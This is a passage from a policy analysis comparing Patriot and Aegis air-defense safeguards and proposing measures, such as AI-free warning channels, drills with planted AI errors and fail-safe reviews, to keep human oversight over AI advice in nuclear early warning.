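Oversight also needs a working link and a system that waits for the answer. The operator who destroyed Flight 752 had neither.

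### Moving the decision to the Air Force

The strictest safeguard of 2003 was the Air Force's ban on Patriot launches without its approval. In Hawley's view, the ban took Patriot "out of the fight". After it took effect, Patriot crews shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also launched no more missiles.

The rule had some merit beyond stopping Patriot launches. Air Force controllers were responsible for the aircraft at risk and had a wider view of the sky than an isolated battery. They might have recognized both the Tornado and the F/A-18. But because no more launches followed, the war did not show how well or how quickly they would have distinguished a friendly jet from a missile.

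Requiring approval could delay a launch until it was too late to stop a ballistic missile. The two mistaken shootdowns killed three airmen, while a Scud that Patriot failed to stop at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 soldiers. If the rule had been in force from the first day of the 2003 war and had let through one missile like that, it could have led to many more deaths than it prevented.

A narrower rule could have required Air Force approval only for targets other than ballistic missiles. This would have protected the Tornado at less risk to the troops Patriot was defending, though the battery would have been more exposed to a real anti-radiation missile. The rule would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer reported a ballistic missile. In 2017, Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

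### The Army's rules and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show that two organizations can use similar automation very differently. Both systems can find a target, identify it and fire without human input, and both let a person stop them. They describe the Army as biased toward the system and the Navy as biased toward the human.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
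| Identification | By hand or automatic | By hand, or with separate automatic rules for queries, identities and false tracks |
| Firing with a person's approval | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Firing unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
| Official attitude | 2002 guidance makes automatic engagement the default | A 1991 training manual warns that equipment may be faulty |
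| Who identifies an aircraft | Crews trained to react quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode |
| Mistaken shootdowns discussed here | Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988; F/A-18, 2024 |

The comparison is good evidence that an organization's rules matter. The Army's guidance and training help explain why crews accepted wrong labels in 2003. At least one crew might have hesitated if the rules had required more skepticism, even with the same software.

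The evidence about the Navy is weaker. The study presents the Vincennes shootdown as a failure by people the Navy had taught to be skeptical of their system, but the manual it quotes dates from three years later. The manual may describe what the Navy taught before 1988, or it may reflect lessons from the shootdown. It also includes advice to assume the worst when time is short, so operators who doubted the equipment would not always hold fire.

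### Is the Navy's approach safer?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither the Army's approach to Patriot nor the Navy's approach to Aegis is fail-safe. They cite the USS Vincennes as evidence that people can misread a system that is working. In December 2024, a month after their study came out, the USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet.

A bias toward human judgment allows errors like that crew's. Aegis displayed the jets as unknown, and people decided they were missiles. The sailors also did not give each other the "forceful backup" that the Navy's approach relies on. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but according to Air Force Times, commanders saw what was happening too late for the call to prevent the loss.

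Officials stressed that the accident was preventable, The Aviationist reports. Defenders of the Navy's approach could reasonably say that the Gettysburg's crew failed to follow it. The Army's defenders could make the same argument, since its crews lacked the training that Patriot required. A fair comparison has to include how well each organization follows its own rules.

Comparing error rates also doesn't show which safeguards worked better, because the difference could come entirely from how often the enemy attacked. Suppose Navy ships engaged 100 real threats (an invented figure) during the Houthi attacks before the Gettysburg fired on the two friendly jets. About 2 percent of the Navy's targets would then have been friendly, compared with 18 percent of Patriot's in 2003. But Patriot had only nine real missiles to engage. If it had engaged 100 and made the same two mistakes, its share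 would also have been about 2 percent.

A fairer test would give Army and Navy crews the same simulated attacks, with the same mix of friendly and hostile aircraft, and vary only the rules about trusting the system. Without such a test, the claim that the Navy's approach is safer remains unproven.

Civil aviation suggests that whether the human or the machine has the final say may matter less than whether people understand the rule. Kahn and colleagues write that Airbus designs its planes to stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing lets pilots override them. Both have good safety records. But two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the company added automated software that it had not explained well to pilots. Patriot's standby procedure had a similar weakness, because it changed the effect of a familiar order.

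### How strong is the evidence?

The ratings below describe the evidence that each safeguard reduces mistaken shots in air defense, or the errors that lead to them. "Absent" means that no public test or comparison supports the safeguard, even if the argument for it is good.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Reason for the rating | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TADMUS displays | Suggestive | Expert teams noticed critical aircraft sooner in a simulator, but the study gave no count of mistaken shots | Redesigning consoles; risk of clutter |
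| More points at which crews can intervene | Absent | No published comparison; the 2003 standby procedure failed | Time during a missile attack |
| Users involved early in design | Suggestive | Accident histories support it, and officers' comments changed the TADMUS display | Early prototypes and slower contracts |
| Added oversight of Patriot firing | Absent | No published results; earlier supervisors often relied on the crew's own information | Time, and dependence on communications |
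| Training on unfamiliar cases | Suggestive | TADMUS training improved performance, but Patriot errors recurred in tests after limited reforms | Training hours and skilled instructors |
| Longer crew experience | Absent | The Army had not made the change by 2017 | Disrupted careers and assignments |
| Air Force control of Patriot firing | Strong that it stopped mistaken shots; absent that it improved judgment | Patriot fired at nothing for the rest of the 2003 war | Ballistic missiles might get through |
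| The Navy's preference for human judgment | Absent | No controlled comparison with the Army; Aegis ships also shot down the wrong aircraft | More qualified people, who must train together |

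## Do present nuclear rules supply the safeguards that worked?

In 1979 and 1980, American warning officers rejected false attacks because satellite and radar data reached them by a route that the faulty computers did not control. Governments have since made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, but none requires a country to keep such a route. Most concern who decides to launch and include little about the advice that person receives.

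### What governments have promised

The broadest promise by nuclear-armed states is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), which the United States, Britain and France submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and intelligence a leader receives. But the paper does not mention AI or define which actions are critical, so an officer who only forwards an AI's assessment might count as human involvement. The three governments also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis, which is hard to reconcile with Blair's estimate of seven minutes for an American president.

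The understanding that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 omits the word "informing". According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The leaders also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI but did not specify what that involves.

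American law is narrower still. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* quotes a statement of policy in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which opposes any use of AI that would weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. That clause covers the steps after the president has decided, so it would not stop an AI from reporting to the president that an attack was certain.

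The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies for achieving this. In the preamble, it expresses concern that AI could distort decisions and leave less time to make them.

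The preamble also lists "cognitive and automation biases" among the technical limitations of AI that affect training data and algorithm design. This misses the main problem, because automation bias is a habit of people who use machines. Even if a government removed every flaw from its training data, its officers might still accept a wrong warning without checking it.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. Such resolutions do not bind states, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against this one. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) reports that the United States and Russia both voted no in committee a month earlier. The American delegation objected that a broader resolution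 on military AI, which the committee approved the same day, could lead to "a global governance regime". Egypt, by contrast, voted for the nuclear resolution but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition, according to a United Nations transcript.

The resolution's preamble attributes the 2022 promise about "informing" decisions only to France and Britain, although the United States also made it. For the United States, it cites the narrower 2024 wording. The difference matters because only the broader 2022 promise covers advice, but it does not prove that Washington has dropped that promise.

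After a September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

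*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as adding that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but being "involved" is weaker than being in control, since a Patriot operator who supervises automatic fire is involved. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement does not mention AI (*China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, Xinhua, 2026).

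| Commitment | On the launch decision | On the advice behind it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Human control | Human involvement in actions "critical to informing" it | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control | Nothing specific | Political promise |
| US defense act, fiscal year 2025 | Human action to carry it out | Not covered by the clause on human action | Statement of policy |
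| UN resolution, 2025 | No autonomous decisions | Human oversight of the whole command system | Not binding |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Humans "involved" | Unclear | Bessent's spoken account |

### A briefing that would break almost no rule

Suppose an AI merges satellite and radar data into one assessment, puts the chance of an attack at 98 percent and recommends a launch. Duty officers forward the assessment without looking at the separate feeds. The president believes it and orders a strike, and missile crews carry out the order by hand.

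A human made the decision, as the 2024 understanding requires, and humans executed it, as American law requires. Humans were also involved throughout, as in Bessent's account. The governments that issued the 2022 paper could argue that the duty officers provided the necessary human involvement. The UN resolution offers the best grounds for objection, but it does not define "oversight" either. A software error could therefore cause a nuclear war without clearly violating any of these commitments.

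Part of the problem is that governments have not said which actions must remain under human control. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study, found that some countries might accept a human on the loop as "human control", while others might require one in the loop. Countries also mean different things by nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In China the term refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and decision-making. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems.

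The debate about autonomous conventional weapons has produced a more specific proposal. Su and colleagues note that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants humans to keep significant control over two critical functions, selecting targets and attacking them. A similar list for nuclear command could include judging whether a detected missile is real and choosing which options the president sees.

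The gap is in an area that worries specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants thought AI could pose extreme risks in decision support, but saw less risk in uses such as warhead research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments.

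The short promises still have value because they reject letting a machine launch nuclear weapons by itself. Their vagueness probably made them easier for rivals to accept, since a detailed rule about warning software would have required officials to discuss secret systems. But they are only a starting point, and Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards".

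### How much time would safeguards take?

The Federation of American Scientists and the Nuclear Threat Initiative mainly propose tests and reviews. The history of air defense and nuclear false alarms suggests four changes inside a warning center that are more specific. The delays listed below are rough estimates based on Blair's timeline for missiles launched from Russia, and nobody measured them in an exercise. An attack from a nearby submarine would leave less time for any delay.

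| Safeguard | Likely delay during an alarm | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of one of two confirming channels | None, if the radars report on schedule | Radars confirm at 10 to 15 minutes; the president gives an order at 17 to 20 |
| Show sensor data and uncertainty beside the AI's advice | Under a minute | Officers have a few more items to read |
| Record a human assessment before showing the AI's | None compared with now; up to three minutes compared with an instant AI assessment | Warning teams already take from minute 1 to minute 4 |
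| Drills with planted AI errors | None | Crews spend the time in training |
| Risk assessment before adoption | None | It delays the system's introduction instead |
| Fail-safe reviews | None | Reviewers work between crises |

Most of these safeguards would use little or none of the president's seven minutes, so lack of time is a weak argument against them. Some would give up time that AI could save, but one panelist at the Federation's meeting argued that slowness can prevent escalation by leaving room for diplomacy.

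### Keeping one channel free of AI

Under this rule, AI could help interpret data from the satellites or the radars, but not both. The other channel would use conventional software and its own team of officers. That team would report before hearing the AI's conclusion, because people who expect an attack may read ambiguous data as confirming it.

If AI processed the satellite data, the president would hear the response options at about minute 9, but the AI-free radars might not report until minute 15. Keeping AI out of the satellite channel would protect the first warning, which shapes everyone's expectations, but it would give up the chance to use AI to reduce satellite false alarms. A compromise is to run the old satellite software alongside the AI and show officers when the two results differ. This could expose a mistake by the AI, but not a fault in the satellite, because both programs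 would use the same satellite data.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for separate channels, but they involved ordinary computer faults rather than AI.

The main objection to excluding AI from one channel is that it makes that channel worse if AI reads sensors better than older software. The exclusion may still be worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a conventional channel gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, and an AI channel on 1 day in 100,000.

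| Two channels | Both give a false alarm on the same day |
|---|---|
| One conventional, one AI, with independent errors | 1 day in 1 billion |
| Both AI, with independent errors | 1 day in 10 billion |
| Both AI, and the second shares 1 percent of the first one's false alarms | 1 day in 10 million |

Two AI channels are the best choice if their errors are independent. But if they share 1 percent of their false alarms, they are 100 times worse than the mixed pair, and they beat it only if they share fewer than 1 in 10,000. Designers could not establish from experience that the shared fraction is that low, because each AI channel would go centuries between false alarms.

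An AI-free channel can also fail, as in June 1980, when a cheap chip caused a false alarm. The aim is to prevent both channels from failing for the same reason.

### What officers see, and when

The second safeguard would show the evidence next to the AI's conclusion. An officer would see which satellites had detected heat and when, and whether the radars had found nothing or any missiles would still be out of range. The last distinction matters because, as in Petrov's case, a blank radar screen is little evidence against an attack until missiles could have come into range.

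Few presidents could interpret raw infrared data, so they would need a short summary, such as "two satellites report launches; radar cannot confirm for six minutes". If Gates's account is right, a report that some sensors had detected nothing might have reassured Brzezinski sooner during the 1980 alarm.

The evidence for this safeguard is suggestive. The Navy's TADMUS display helped officers notice important aircraft earlier, but they made less use of the panel showing evidence for and against a threat. Students in Skitka's study often followed wrong instructions even though an accurate gauge was on the same screen, so showing people the evidence does not ensure that they use it.

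The uncertainty figure is also open to doubt. An AI might give a 90 percent chance of attack, but nobody can check whether real attacks follow nine out of ten such warnings, because there have been no such attacks. A precise number could make an assessment seem better tested than it is. It would be more honest to show how the system performed in simulations and explain that these may not resemble a real attack.

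The console could hide the AI's assessment until officers had entered their own, to make them use the evidence. American warning teams already report no, medium or high confidence. An officer would record one of these levels and a brief reason. After seeing the AI's answer, the officer could change the rating, but the console would save both versions. Investigators could later see whether the AI had changed anyone's mind, which would help provide the "auditable lines of accountability" that the Federation of American Scientists recommends.

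Only indirect evidence supports having people answer before they see the advice. Wrong advice misled people less often in the aircraft identification experiments, which used this order, than in Skitka's experiments. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and none tested both orders.

An officer who commits to an answer may also defend it too stubbornly, as the Vincennes's tactical information coordinator did when he clung to his belief that the aircraft was an F-14. Recording a first impression could reinforce that kind of mistake and lead an officer to reject an AI's correct finding that an alarm was false. The officer's judgment also wouldn't be fully independent if AI had raised the alarm.

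The rule may suit intelligence work better, because analysts usually have more time. Before asking the chatbot, the analyst in the Chinese ship case could have written down what the manifest seemed to show. A reviewer might then have noticed that the nuclear claim appeared only after the chatbot's answer.

### Drills with planted errors

A warning crew could train with an AI that is right several times and then reports an attack that isn't happening. Another drill should have the AI correctly identify a false alarm while other indicators look threatening. Without this second kind of drill, a crew could score perfectly by ignoring the AI every time.

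The simulated nuclear crisis experiment offers some support for planting AI errors in drills, because participants who had seen the AI fail once were much less likely to launch on its advice. But Patriot crews still made errors in unfamiliar situations after instructors added the 2003 incidents to their training, so the planted errors would need to change from drill to drill.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the military to run similar tests before it adopts a system, using operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests need many repetitions. If crews accept a wrong warning 10 percent of the time, it takes 29 drills to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that error even once. A few successful exercises would therefore be weak evidence that a crew was safe.

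The most serious objection to drills with convincing false warnings is that they could cause the emergency they are meant to prevent. In November 1979, a simulated attack reached NORAD's live screens. Crews should practice on equipment with no connection to the live system, even though this makes the drill less realistic. Another weakness is that presidents, who most need the practice, may be the least likely to attend.

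### Assessment before adoption

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon, STRATCOM and the agency responsible for American warheads develop a standard way of assessing AI before using it in nuclear systems. They would test how often a model invents information, whether operators rely on the model too much, and whether an enemy could manipulate it. The Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that oversees the nuclear arsenal.

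For a warning center, this would mean testing officers and software together. An AI might score well alone but cause more mistakes once officers stopped checking the sensors. The Federation's 2026 report also recommends "firebreaks", which would prevent a tool approved for one task from being used for a more dangerous one without new tests and permission. For example, if software were approved to sort satellite images, officers could not start using it to estimate the chance of an attack just because they liked it.

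The defense act for fiscal year 2026 already requires part of this, a standard assessment framework for the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the research group LawAI. But the Federation warns against assuming that such a general framework will suit nuclear systems, which probably need much higher standards.

Patriot's history supports testing, because testers found a flaw in the system before it went to war. But the Army deployed it without fixing the flaw, which shows the main weakness of testing. An assessment is useful only if someone has the authority to delay or reject a system that fails it. Developers may also update an AI after the test, which could make the results outdated.

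The proposal also has a gap, because it covers only warhead maintenance and NC3. Special Operations Command's chatbot, which reportedly misidentified cargo on the Chinese ship, would probably not have fallen under either, so the analyst could have caused the same false alarm with the whole framework in force.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These reviews are independent, periodic examinations of how accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorized people could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. They cover the whole nuclear system, including the connections between its parts, so they could catch problems that a test of one product would miss.

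Reviewers might start with the president's briefing and trace each statement back to its source, marking every point where AI had selected, summarized or interpreted information. They might find that an intelligence report and a missile warning both depended on the same model. The reviewers would need both nuclear and AI expertise. The Initiative points out that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand the technology.

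The investigation of the June 1980 false alarm led SAC to tighten its rules for alerting bombers. But that review followed an accident, and there is no comparable evidence that routine reviews prevent accidents.

The main objection is that governments would choose the reviewers and could keep embarrassing findings secret. A review every few years would also miss most updates to a language model, so it would have to be combined with new tests whenever a system changed significantly.

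### Could other states verify any of this?

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer in a bunker is reading sensor data or an AI's summary. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's nuclear weapons. Inspectors would not solve the problem, because a government could change its software after they left. It would also have good reason to keep them out, since details of its warning software could help an enemy deceive that software.

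Nuclear inspections are a poor model for overseeing AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors uranium and plutonium, physical materials that inspectors can measure. In an essay in the Federation's 2026 report, the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda explains that there is no equally clear way to define a dangerous quantity of computing power. People at the meeting also doubted that anyone could create an AI version of the whole nonproliferation system, and preferred smaller steps such as shared definitions and regular talks between experts.

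Governments could provide partial evidence by publishing their rules, as the UN resolution urges, or by letting foreign officers watch a drill on a training system. Observers would then know that a procedure existed, but not whether crews would follow it in a crisis.

Verification matters less for most of these safeguards than for limits on missiles. A country that gives up missiles may become weaker if its rival cheats, but keeping one warning channel free of AI reduces a country's own chance of starting a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. The United States could therefore adopt most of these safeguards without waiting for Russia or China.

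This argument is weaker for safeguards that slow a response. A government that suspects its rival of automating nuclear decisions may feel pressure to speed up its own. Su and colleagues report that nuclear-armed states seem to be holding more firmly to plans to launch before enemy warheads land, although relying on AI could make such plans more dangerous. They suggest that shared recognition of this danger could create an opportunity for talks.

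The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could help even without inspections. If American forces again prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened. China could not check the explanation immediately, but it could see whether the aircraft turned back.
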